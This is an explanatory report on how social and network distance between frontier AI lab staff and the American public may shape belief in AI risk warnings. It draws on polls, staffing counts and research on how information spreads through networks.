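# Social distance between AI insiders and the public, and belief in AI risk information

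## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and much of what the public hears about the dangers of those systems starts with people who work there. These employees are few and cluster in a handful of cities, and most of the public has never met one. Sociologists use "social distance" to mean how far apart two people or groups are. The question is whether that distance changes what the public believes when AI's builders report on its risks.

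In September 2026, 74 percent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet only 26 percent of the people in a Politico poll that month thought AI leaders were warning of threats to human survival as a marketing stunt, as Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The two polls had different samples, so they cannot show which individuals held both views. But if both figures hold for the whole country, at least 48 percent of adults distrust the leaders and still don't call the warnings a stunt. That is weaker than believing the warnings, but it is enough to show that trust in a speaker and belief in a claim can differ.

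### Insiders and what they report

In this report, an AI insider is a person who works, or recently worked, at a frontier lab and sees evidence that outsiders cannot. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A university lecturer in machine learning is an AI expert but not an insider, and usually knows little more than anyone else about a model that a lab has not released.

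The difference shows up in what the two groups worry about. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in industry, universities and government what worried them most about AI. Their answers, which the team described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, were very different from the extinction warnings in the headlines. Most of those researchers are probably not insiders, so insiders could be worried about extinction even if experts in general aren't.

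Insiders also have different incentives. A chief executive has investors to please, while a researcher who resigns in protest may have given up a salary to speak. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest that September, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". The Quinnipiac poll asked only about leaders, so its 74 percent figure is weak evidence of how the public would judge that researcher.

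Risk information means any claim about the dangers or safety of AI, including warnings, reassurances and test results. The definition covers all of these because distrust of a lab can make people calmer if they discount its warnings, or more worried if they discount its reassurances. A poll that finds widespread fear of AI therefore does not show that people believe insiders. People may be afraid because they believe the warnings, because they disbelieve the reassurances, or because of films or their own use of a chatbot.

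Concentration is the share of AI expertise that a few firms and cities hold. It is a feature of the industry, but it affects distance, which is a relation between two people or groups. If the same number of insiders were spread evenly across a country's towns, more of the public would have one as a neighbour. Concentration also means that many of the people best able to check a lab's claim work for that lab or a rival.

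### Two kinds of distance

A tie is a relationship between two people who know each other. Ties between friends or relatives are strong, and ties between acquaintances are weak. Network distance is the number of ties in the shortest chain connecting two people. A man whose sister works at OpenAI is one step from an AI insider, and his colleague at the hardware store is two steps away.

Perceived distance is how different two people or groups are or feel. In 1925, the American sociologist Emory Bogardus began measuring something close to it by asking people how near they would let a member of another group come. The answers ranged from relative by marriage, through friend, neighbour and co-worker, to someone they would bar from the country.

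A person can be one step away from someone in a social network and still find them foreign, or feel close to someone they have no known connection to. Suppose a woman and her neighbour of ten years hold each other's spare keys, but he speaks another language at home, votes the other way and keeps hours she finds peculiar. The network distance between them is a single step, yet he still feels foreign to her. She may also feel she knows an actor she watches play a doctor on television every week, though she could name no chain of acquaintances connecting them. Viewers of a popular American medical drama of the early 1970s evidently felt this way about its star, Robert Young. According to Television Academy's *Marcus Welby MD*, they sent him thousands of letters asking for advice on life's problems.

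Psychologists call such one-sided bonds parasocial relationships, and they are common. Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) studied them with 3,085 participants in *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*. People rated someone they had never met as better at meeting their emotional needs than an acquaintance, though not as good as a partner or a very close friend, according to University of Essex's *Watching YouTube cheers people up more than meeting casual friends* (2024). Meeting someone's emotional needs is different from being believed by them, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a warning from an AI insider must fail because the listener has never met one.

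Feeling unlike a group is also different from disliking it. Karakayali (2009), in *Social distance and affective orientations*, described five ways in which people see groups they regard as "them" rather than "us": as competitors, allies, symbols of otherness, saviors or ambivalent figures. A person could see a frontier lab's staff in any of these ways, and would presumably interpret their warnings differently depending on which.

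Researchers sometimes combine the two kinds of distance. *Psychological distance to science* (Rutjens, 2025) describes a questionnaire whose social distance items include both "I rarely interact with scientists in real life" and "Scientists are very different from me". A high score can therefore come from a lack of contact, a feeling of being different from scientists, or both.

### Hearing, believing, checking, consenting

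The question "Do people listen to AI insiders?" covers four outcomes. A person can hear a claim, believe it, be able to check it, and accept a policy based on it. Any of these can happen without the next, and social distance may not affect them all equally.

Social ties most plainly affect whether people hear of an idea. *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2018) describes a farming trial in which researchers trained a few people in pit planting, sowing crops in dug pits, and then tracked how the idea spread through local networks. Among farmers with no direct connection to a trained person, the share who had heard of the method rose from 22 to 39 percent between the first year and the third, the share who knew how to do it rose from 6 to 15 percent, and the share who used it rose from 1 to 4 percent.

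Believing a warning takes more than hearing it. *Networks* (2016), a review of the economics of social networks, covers a study of how small loans spread through villages. The study's model separates information passing, in which friends make a person aware that the loans exist, from endorsement, in which friends' own decisions influence that person's choice. An acquaintance who forwards an AI insider's warning without comment is only passing information.

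AI risk differs most from farming in whether people can check claims for themselves. A doubtful farmer can dig a few pits in a corner of a field and wait for the harvest, but a doubtful citizen cannot rerun a frontier lab's safety tests and has to rely on someone's word. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. An independent evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or inspects its safety practice, can check the lab's claims on the public's behalf. The public is still dependent, but on the evaluator's word instead of the lab's, which may be a large improvement.

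The last outcome is consent to a policy. This depends on legitimacy, which means that people accept a rule or decision as rightly made, even if they dislike the result. Politicians already cite insiders' claims. Common Dreams (2026) reported that the US senator Bernie Sanders, calling for federal intervention, said that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future.

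Believing a warning about AI and consenting to action on it do not always go together. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the political message-testing consultancy Engagious, included six proposed interventions on AI. Respondents supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so some consented without believing the warning. The same messages did not make a plausible case for worry. Other people believe the warning but do little about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

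Even when two risks come to feel closer by similar amounts, support for the related policies can change by very different amounts. In the experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives in futures with different policies. One set of stories was about science funding and the other about satellite cybersecurity. Compared with a ready-made vignette, writing the stories made the two risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Attitudes to the policies moved by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites, more than three times as much.

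### Three answers

One answer is that distance makes people disbelieve insiders. The strongest version of this argument is that people learn what to believe largely from those around them, and almost nobody knows an insider. Insiders also work every day with evidence that clashes with ordinary experience. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts most people, who find AI only modestly useful, with the many people building it who fear that it could destroy humanity. On this view, the insiders' account sounds like science fiction to people who don't hear it through someone they trust.

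Research on science in general gives this some support. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 1,541 internet users in South Africa and found that many of those who trusted science most knew scientists personally, while those who trusted it least had the least contact with science. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who already trust science are more likely to study it and make friends in it. Rutjens reported experiments that avoid this problem. Participants who read a short advertisement presenting a field of research as close to them had warmer attitudes to it a week later. But the advertisements didn't introduce participants to any scientists. They also changed how near the research seemed in time, place and certainty as well as socially, so it is unclear which of these changes warmed participants' attitudes.

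A rival answer is that listeners care about a speaker's motives and values, and hardly about social distance. People often take advice from strangers, such as pharmacists and weather forecasters, and often ignore relatives. On this view, they judge whether the speaker is competent, is honest and means them well, which together make up source credibility. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, asked 2,780 people in the United States to judge scientists from agronomists to zoologists. Perceived morality and competence mattered most for trust, ahead of warmth and assertiveness, and trust predicted willingness to give scientists influence over social problems.

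The public dispute over AI warnings fits this answer because it is nearly all about motive. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated a warning about jobs just after the company unveiled a powerful new model, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed such talk from chief executives partly to fundraising and partly to ego, while others thought the concern could be genuine. A warning about one's own product looks like a statement against interest, a claim expected to harm the person or firm making it, and listeners have reason to believe such claims. But saying "our product is dangerously powerful" may also attract investors.

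These two answers overlap because shared values are a kind of likeness, so a person who says "they don't want what I want" is also reporting perceived distance. The answers differ on network distance, meaning whether knowing an insider, or knowing someone who does, adds anything once the listener has judged the insider's character. Even if it doesn't, acquaintance might be how people come to judge character.

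The remaining answer is that distance has little effect on whether people believe the warnings, but a large effect on whether they can check them and consent to what is done about them. Its best evidence is the September contrast. Millions of people who have never met an insider, and who distrust the bosses, still don't dismiss the warnings. But they can't find out whether a particular claim is true, and they have no part in deciding what to do about it. On this view the harm comes later, when a government restricts something people want, or permits something they fear, on the word of a small group they cannot question. The 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll who favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards seem to want someone other than the labs to do the checking. The Engagious result is the obvious difficulty for this view, because those respondents readily backed rules.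 But approving a proposal in a survey is easy, and people question a rule's legitimacy only when it starts to burden them.

### The study nobody seems to have done

Comparing two people with the same politics, schooling and news habits, one of whom has a cousin at a frontier lab, would help to separate the three answers. If network distance causes disbelief, the person with the cousin should believe insiders' reports more. If motives matter instead, the two should believe the reports equally as long as they judge insiders equally honest. If distance mainly affects checking and consent, their beliefs should match, but the person with the cousin can ask questions that the other cannot, and may feel differently about a law that depends on the answers.

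No published study appears to make that comparison, or to measure both a person's network distance from AI insiders and their belief in AI risk, though a short search could have missed one. The closest is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which collected risk estimates from 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard University. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Thirty-five people changed their answer, 29 of them upwards. Before the talk, familiarity with the subject had no significant link to people's estimates; afterwards, those more familiar with it gave somewhat lower ones. So hearing an argument can change newcomers' estimates, at least in the short term. The study did not measure whom the participants knew, and people who choose to attend a talk on extinction at Harvard are not representative of the public.

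Most other work compares groups. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of AI experts. The two groups differed widely in enthusiasm, but both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also compares the two groups. Such surveys cannot show whether members of the public who know an expert disagree with experts any less.

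The case therefore has to combine separate studies, and each needs an assumption before it applies to the question. The South African survey recorded personal contact with all kinds of scientists, few of whom were warning about their own employer's product. The polls measure belief in AI risk but not social ties. The farming trial comes closest to the right design, because the researchers chose whom to train and could then trace how far the knowledge spread. Applying its result to AI means assuming that a warning about a model nobody outside the lab has examined spreads like a tip about planting.

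## How far most people are from the builders of AI

An estimate of how many people know an AI insider depends on how many insiders there are, how many people each of them knows, and where those acquaintances live. Headcounts give a rough estimate of the first, and research on personal networks gives one of the second. The third is mostly guesswork, though knowing where AI jobs are located helps.

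### Where the AI jobs are

In June 2026, 751,000 workers in the United States and Canada had AI skills, according to *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), by the commercial property company CBRE. Nearly 99,000 of them, or 13 percent, were in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about 2 percent of the two countries' people. Roughly one Bay Area resident in 78 is an AI-skilled worker, compared with one person in 570 elsewhere in the two countries. Together, the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, D.C., have 37 percent of AI jobs in the United States but only about a tenth of its people.

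Job advertisements are also geographically concentrated. The Bay Area alone accounted for 13 percent of American AI postings, according to *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Venture capital for AI is much more concentrated than jobs, with the region attracting 80 percent of the country's total since 2020, according to CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026).

AI development has also moved from universities to companies. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, a yearly statistical report, found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. This probably adds to the distance between AI developers and the public, because every American state has universities and a professor meets hundreds of students a year, whereas the leading companies have a few offices and keep their work private.

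### Counting the insiders

Most AI-skilled workers are not insiders. CBRE used LinkedIn data to count them in every industry. Even in the Bay Area, only 52 percent work for technology companies. In Dallas, a quarter work in professional and business services and a fifth in finance. CBRE's count would include an engineer who builds fraud detection for a Dallas bank, but unlike insiders, she has never seen a frontier lab's model before its release.

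The labs are small. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026) put that company's staff at roughly 4,500 in July. The number is probably higher now, since Tetley (2026) reported in March that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimated that Google DeepMind had 4,013 employees in March 2026, though other counts are nearer 6,000.

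The lower figures add up to about 13,800 people at the three labs. That total includes recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, many of whom learn little about unreleased models, and it leaves out every other company that might count as a frontier lab.

A better figure comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten AI companies in August 2026. People in these jobs are the most likely to see evidence that outsiders cannot. The count is too low because Zeki used public information and left out people who recently left the industry, as well as managers and executives, who also see much of this evidence. But it is too high as a count of Americans' possible acquaintances, because it covers the whole world. These errors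 partly cancel, so 20,900 is a reasonable working number. CBRE's count is 36 times as large, even though it covers only two countries.

### The chance of knowing one

Most people cannot say how many people they know, so McCormick, Salganik and Zheng (2010), in *How many people do you know?*, estimated it from telephone surveys that asked Americans how many people they knew with particular first names, such as Michael or Nicole. Official records show how common each name is, so the answers can be used to estimate the total number of people someone knows. Two people counted as knowing each other if they would recognise each other, could get in touch, and had been in contact in the past two years. The mean was 611 people, higher than the median of about 470 because a few people know a very large number.

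Suppose that a person knows k people, that there are N insiders in a population of P, and that insiders are mixed evenly through it. Each acquaintance then has a chance of N/P of being an insider. The chance that none of the k acquaintances is one is (1 − N/P) multiplied by itself k times, which is very close to e^(−kN/P), where e is about 2.718. So the chance of knowing at least one insider is:

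1 − e^(−kN/P)

If k is 611, N is 20,900 and P is 340 million, roughly the population of the United States, then kN/P is 0.038 and the chance of knowing at least one insider is 3.7 percent. If N includes only the 13,800 staff of the three labs, the chance is 2.4 percent. If N includes all 751,000 AI-skilled workers, and P is the 382 million people of the United States and Canada, the chance of knowing at least one of those workers is 70 percent. So most people probably know somebody who works with AI, but very few know somebody who builds the most capable systems. A poll that asked "Do you know anyone who works in AI?" would therefore be almost useless for measuring contact with insiders.

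### What clustering does

Insiders are spread unevenly through the population. The 20,900 insiders have about 12.8 million acquaintance ties in total. If 60 percent of these were with the Bay Area's 7.7 million residents and the rest were scattered across the country, Bay Area residents would have an average of about one tie each to an insider. Some would have several and others none, so 63 percent would know at least one insider, compared with 1.5 percent of other Americans.

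The table gives the same calculation for three numbers of insiders. The last row doubles the working number, to allow for growth and for people who have recently left.

| Number of insiders | Share who know one if insiders are evenly mixed | Bay Area residents, with clustering | Other Americans, with clustering | Whole country, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,800 | 2.4% | 48% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
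| 20,900 | 3.7% | 63% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 41,800 | 7.2% | 86% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

Clustering lowers the national figure because many ties go to people who already know an insider. It also means that, in the middle row, about half of the Americans who know an insider live in one region.

The 60 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured it. If it were 40 percent, 48 percent of Bay Area residents and 2.3 percent of other Americans would know an insider. If it were 80 percent, 73 percent of Bay Area residents and 0.8 percent of other Americans would. Either way, the share outside the Bay Area stays below one in forty.

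These numbers bear on the idea that people believe insiders only when they know one. In Jain's survey, 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, about nine times the share of Americans who would know an insider on the middle estimate. Even if everyone who knows an insider held this belief, most believers would have got it some other way. Knowing an insider could still affect how firmly people believe, or whether they believe a particular claim about a particular model.

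In other countries, the distance depends on where the labs put their offices. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). If each of them knew 611 different people in Britain, about one Briton in a thousand would know someone who works there. DeepMind began in London, and if half of its 4,013 staff live in Britain, just under 2 percent of Britons know someone at one of the two companies, which is close to the figure for Americans outside the Bay Area.

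London may be losing some of its AI leaders to California. Google has been concentrating its AI leadership at its Mountain View headquarters, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google's AI research, moved there this year, as did the head of an important coding project. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same shift, citing three DeepMind engineers. A Google spokesperson disputed this account and said that much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London. A few managers moving hardly changes how many Britons know an insider, but it may change how much those insiders can tell them.

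### Where the estimate could be wrong

The average of 611 describes ordinary Americans, but ties are mutual, so the evenly mixed figure depends on how many people an *insider* knows, which nobody has measured. An insider who speaks at conferences and has changed jobs often might know 1,000 people, which would raise the figure from 3.7 to 6.0 percent. One who moved to California from Warsaw at 25 and works 60-hour weeks might know far fewer Americans. The name surveys also date from the late 1990s, before social media made it easier to stay in touch with old classmates.

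Insiders also know one another, which leaves them fewer acquaintances among the public. If 200 of an insider's 611 acquaintances are other insiders, only 411 are outsiders, and the evenly mixed figure falls to 2.5 percent. Staff moves between companies suggest that insiders' circles overlap heavily. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Zeki's data. Many people who leave one AI company therefore remain insiders at another.

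People can also know an insider without realizing it. A woman may chat every week with a man at her climbing gym without learning that he tests models for OpenAI. The formula still counts her as one step from an insider, so it overstates how many people could hear a warning first hand.

A survey could replace most of these guesses. To estimate the size of groups that are hard to count, such as people who inject drugs, researchers already ask a sample of the public how many members of the group they know, then apply the same arithmetic in reverse. Asking the same question about staff at named AI companies would give the share of people who know an insider directly.

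The small number of people who know an insider also helps explain why it is so hard to compare them with people who don't. If 2.9 percent of Americans know one, a poll of 1,000 would find about 29 of them. That is enough to show that the share is nearer 3 percent than 10. But any percentage calculated from 29 people has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the poll could not show whether they believed insiders more than other people did unless the difference were enormous. Finding 400 of them would take about 14,000 interviews, and about half of the 400 would live in the Bay Area, which differs from the rest of the country in many other ways.

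### Friends of friends

Far more people know someone who knows an AI insider than know an insider themselves. If a hardware store worker in Ohio has 611 acquaintances, all living outside the Bay Area, and 1.5 percent of them know an insider, he could in theory reach one through any of about nine people. If ties were otherwise random, almost everyone in the country would have at least one such acquaintance.

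For him, though, nine is probably an upper bound, because people tend to have ties with others like themselves (homophily). Most insiders have degrees, often advanced ones, and earn a lot. Their acquaintances outside the Bay Area are likely to be old college friends, former colleagues and relatives in similar jobs.

A made-up example shows how much homophily could matter. Suppose a third of Americans outside the Bay Area have degrees, and these graduates have 90 percent of that population's ties to insiders. Then about 4 percent of graduates know an insider, against 0.2 percent of everyone else. If four-fifths of a non-graduate's 611 acquaintances are also non-graduates, about six of the 611 know an insider, and most of those six are graduates. If 95 percent are non-graduates, the number falls to between two and three, and about one non-graduate in thirteen has no acquaintance who knows an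 insider. Graduates would have more than nine such acquaintances in both cases, and the average across everyone barely changes. Homophily mainly shifts indirect ties towards people who already resemble the insiders.

Even six may overstate a person's access to insiders, because acquaintances tend to know one another. The six could all belong to one church and know the same parishioner's daughter, who works at Anthropic. If she never talks about her work, none of them can pass on anything from her. Independent connections to several insiders would be more useful, since the person could compare what he heard from each.

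### AI jobs are spreading

There is good evidence that AI work is becoming less concentrated. According to CBRE, the number of AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada grew by 45 percent in the year to mid-2026, and by at least that much in Atlanta, Philadelphia, Dallas, Washington and Chicago. The Bay Area added more than 20,000 of these workers. If it added only slightly more than that, its AI workforce grew by only about 25 percent, and its share of the total fell from about 15 to 13 percent. Some of the growth could be people adding AI to their LinkedIn profiles, but there is no obvious reason they would do so more in Atlanta than in San Francisco.

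Brookings found movement in the same direction over a longer period. In 2021, *The geography of AI* found that the Bay Area and 13 other metropolitan areas had over half of the country's AI activity, measured by such things as patents, conference papers and job postings. By 2025, Brookings put 30 areas in its top two groups, with two "superstars" in the Bay Area and 28 strong but less dominant areas. The two counts are not strictly comparable because Brookings changed its measures and categories, and it described "only modest diffusion" beyond the main centres.

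This spread makes an ordinary person more likely to know someone who understands AI. Even with every Bay Area worker left out, the formula gives a 66 percent chance that a person elsewhere in the United States or Canada knows an AI-skilled worker. When a warning arrives, the engineer at the Dallas bank can tell her brother whether a claim about a model's behaviour is technically plausible, and he may trust her more than anyone at a lab. But she could not tell him whether the claim was true of a model that only the lab's staff had used.

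Jobs at the frontier labs are growing quickly, and hiring is spreading across more companies and regions. Research and engineering staff have grown by roughly 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic, according to Zeki. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, while Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained the most. But the labs' staff is still so small that this growth does little to raise most people's chances of knowing an insider. Even if insiders were spread evenly through the population, there would have to be about 386,000 of them, more than 18 times the working number, before half of Americans knew one.

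## How a warning spreads beyond the insiders' own circle

If only about 3 percent of Americans know an AI insider, nearly everyone who hears an insider's warning must hear it through other people or the media. These routes differ in how far they spread a warning and how much they help people believe it.

### Acquaintances and news

Acquaintances are often better than friends at carrying news from one group to another. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) explains that the closer two people are, the more friends they tend to share. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla will probably get to know each other through her, and news that reaches one of the three will soon reach the others. Granovetter called a tie a "bridge" if it provides the only path between two parts of a network. He argued that bridges are weak ties, because a strong tie would soon lead to other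 paths between those parts.

An insider's close friends in San Francisco probably know one another and already hear a lot about AI, so a warning told over dinner may reach the same thirty people several times. An old classmate in Ohio who hears from the insider once a year can pass the warning to people who would not otherwise hear it.

Granovetter's best-known evidence came from people in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who found their job through a contact, 17 percent saw that contact at least twice a week, 56 percent less than twice a week but more than once a year, and 28 percent once a year or less. These figures do not prove that acquaintances are better sources than friends, because most people have far more acquaintances and would hear more from them by chance alone. Granovetter acknowledged this objection but had no data to settle it. Watts, in *Weak Ties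 and the Origins of Network Science*, points out that Granovetter's famous paper is almost entirely qualitative.

News of jobs seldom travelled far by word of mouth. When Granovetter traced how people had heard of their jobs, 39 percent had heard directly from the employer, 45 percent through one intermediary, and only 3 percent through more than two. He compared hearing of a job at fifth hand to reading about it in a newspaper, since in neither case does anyone put in a good word for the applicant. An AI warning passed through four people has a similar weakness, because the last of them cannot vouch for the insider who started it.

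### Opinion leaders and broadcasts

Newspapers, television and social media reach far more people than chains of acquaintances do. In 1955 the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described a "two-step flow", in which the media reach opinion leaders, who then influence the people around them. If a nurse follows AI news closely and her colleagues ask her what she makes of a story, they will probably adopt her opinion, though they may be many steps from any insider. Granovetter drew on this research when he wrote that people rarely act on information from the mass media unless it also reaches them through personal ties.

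Social media data can show how much of an item's audience comes from one big broadcast and how much from people passing it on. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced about a billion postings of news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. For each one they built a tree showing who had picked up the item from whom, and calculated the average distance between pairs of people in the tree. If everyone gets an item directly from one account, any two recipients are two steps apart, so the average is close to 2. If people pass it along in long chains, the average is much higher.

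"The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion" measures how items spread on Twitter by the average number of steps between any two people in a sharing chain. This average was usually low, and it was no higher for the most popular items. Popularity depended mainly on the size of the largest single broadcast, though items with audiences of the same size could spread in very different ways. Big successes of any kind were rare, at roughly one posting in a million. Platforms have changed how they choose what to show people since 2012, so the exact pattern may have changed too.

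This suggests that one journalist or celebrity with a large following matters more to an insider with a warning than dozens of helpful friends. Someone who resigns publicly, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026, can get that kind of attention without knowing anybody famous.

### Claims that need more than one source

News of a warning may spread through a population differently from belief in it. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which a person can catch from one contact, from complex contagions, which require contact with two or more people. A football score is a simple contagion, because someone who hears it from one colleague doesn't need a second to confirm it before passing it on. Joining a strike or trying an unproven technology is usually complex, because people want to see others do it first.

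The spread of a complex contagion depends on the number of different sources, so a tenth conversation with the same person does not replace a first conversation with somebody else. A simple contagion can spread through repeated contact with one person. If each contact with a sick colleague carries a 10 percent chance of infection, ten contacts with that colleague carry a 65 percent chance.

Centola and Macy gave several reasons why people might need more than one source, and credibility is the most relevant to AI. A surprising story sounds less like one person's invention when several people tell it. They thought people needed even more confirmation when the story came from a socially distant contact. An AI insider's warning fits this description well. The news that a researcher has resigned over safety is a simple contagion, but the belief that the researcher is right is probably closer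 to a complex one.

A weak tie, such as the one to the classmate in Ohio, can bring the warning to a town where nobody else has heard it, but then nobody else there can confirm it. Centola and Macy therefore considered a bridge's width, the number of ties it contains, as well as its length. A single long tie is enough to carry news, but a doubtful claim may need several ties between the same two groups.

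Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested how a behavior spreads among 1,528 people recruited from health websites. He randomly assigned each person a place in an online network with six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In half of the networks, a person's buddies were often buddies of one another. In the other half, Centola kept the number of ties the same but rewired them at random, which removed most of this overlap and created shortcuts across the network. He then had one randomly chosen member of each network invite their buddies to join a health forum. Whenever someone joined, their buddies received an invitation too.

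In six paired three-week trials, 54 percent of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38 percent in the random ones. The forum also spread more than four times faster in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one, and a third added a smaller increase. Having more friends in the forum also seemed to make members more committed to it. According to HealthDay, 15 percent of members with one friend in the forum came back to it, compared with more than 30 percent of those with two and more than 40 percent of those with three.

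The buddies could not talk to one another and did not know who the others were, so participants were responding to how many of them joined, not to closeness with any of them. That is encouraging for insiders, who are strangers to almost everyone. But accepting that a new technology might kill everyone is a much bigger step than spending a few minutes registering for a free website, and people might need more sources, or a different kind of source, before they take it.

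Later work suggests that clustering helps less often than this experiment implies. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) simulated behaviours that people adopt with one probability when they know a few adopters and a higher probability once that number passes a threshold. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5 percent margin in only 22 percent of the combinations of probabilities. Overlapping ties give people more reinforcement, but random ties reach more people, and reach usually mattered as much or more. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) also found that long ties speed up the spread once a few people adopt without waiting for confirmation.

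Some people accept AI warnings without much confirmation, such as those who raised their estimates of extinction risk after the Harvard talk. If even a small share of the public is like them, a warning can spread widely through long ties and broadcasts, and the people it convinces become second and third sources for their more doubtful friends.

### Opinions as averages

Belief need not switch on at a threshold. People may adjust an estimate a little each time they hear someone else's. Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, analysed a model in which everyone repeatedly takes the average of their neighbours' opinions:

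b(t) = T b(t − 1)

Here b(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs in round t, and T is a table of the weight each person gives to every other. Someone with ten neighbours, who may include themselves, gives each a weight of one tenth. If the network is connected, beliefs converge on a single value.

Homophily can slow this process a great deal. Suppose a woman has nine friends in her own group and one outside it. The outsider accounts for 10 percent of her new opinion, and the rest comes from people in her group. Doubling her friends to eighteen inside and two outside changes nothing, because outsiders still account for 10 percent. But if everyone passes a message to everyone they know, extra friends speed it up, and homophily has no effect on the average time it takes. Golub and Jackson found the same patterns when they simulated these processes on more than 80 real high school friendship networks.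 They measured how quickly the simulations settled, and did not observe students changing their minds.

The speed of agreement and the final result are easy to calculate for two groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that insiders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 percent and the public puts it at 5 percent. In each round, insiders give a weight of 0.9 to their own view and 0.1 to the public's, while the public gives 0.99 to its own view and 0.01 to the insiders'. After one round, the insiders' estimate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5, or 54.5 percent, and the public's is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 60, or 5.55 percent. The gap has shrunk from 55 points to 48.95, or 0.89 times its original size.

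The gap between the insiders' belief and the public's shrinks by the same factor every round. If a is the weight that insiders put on their own group and b is the weight that the public puts on its own, the factor is a + b − 1. The insiders' share of the final common view is (1 − b) / (2 − a − b). The table shows the results for three sets of weights.

| Insiders' weight on their own group | Public's weight on its own group | Gap left after each round | Insiders' share of the final view | Final estimate, starting from 60% and 5% |
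|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 89% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 90% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 10% | 44% | 29% |

With the weights in the top row, the gap halves in about six rounds, mostly because the insiders fall from 60 to about 35 percent while the public rises only from 5 to 7.5. In the middle row, the public gives insiders a tenth as much weight as in the top row. The gap closes at almost the same rate, but only because the insiders give up nearly all of their view, so the speed doesn't indicate how much influence each group has. If each group listens much more to the other, as in the bottom row, nine-tenths of the gap disappears in one round.

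Through personal ties alone, the public would give insiders a weight far below 0.01. In Golub and Jackson's model, a person's influence on the final view equals their share of all the ties in the network. If 20,900 insiders each have as many acquaintances as other Americans do, they have about 0.006 percent of the ties and the same share of the influence. If insiders give the public a weight of 0.1, as in the top row, that share means the public gives insiders a weight of only about 0.000006. The weight of 0.01 that gives insiders 9 percent of the influence is around 1,600 times larger. Media attention or a reputation for expertise can produce a weight that large.

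The example also shows a weakness in the model, since insiders would be foolish to cut their estimate from 60 to 35 percent because people who have never seen the evidence disagree. Averaging can be sensible in the first round if everyone starts with equally good but imperfect evidence. By later rounds people are counting the same evidence again, and the model treats a guess as if it were an observation. Real insiders probably give the public's opinion on technical questions almost no weight. The public would then eventually come round to the insiders' view, although at 0.01 a round it would take 69 rounds to close half the gap. The model does not specify how long a round lasts.

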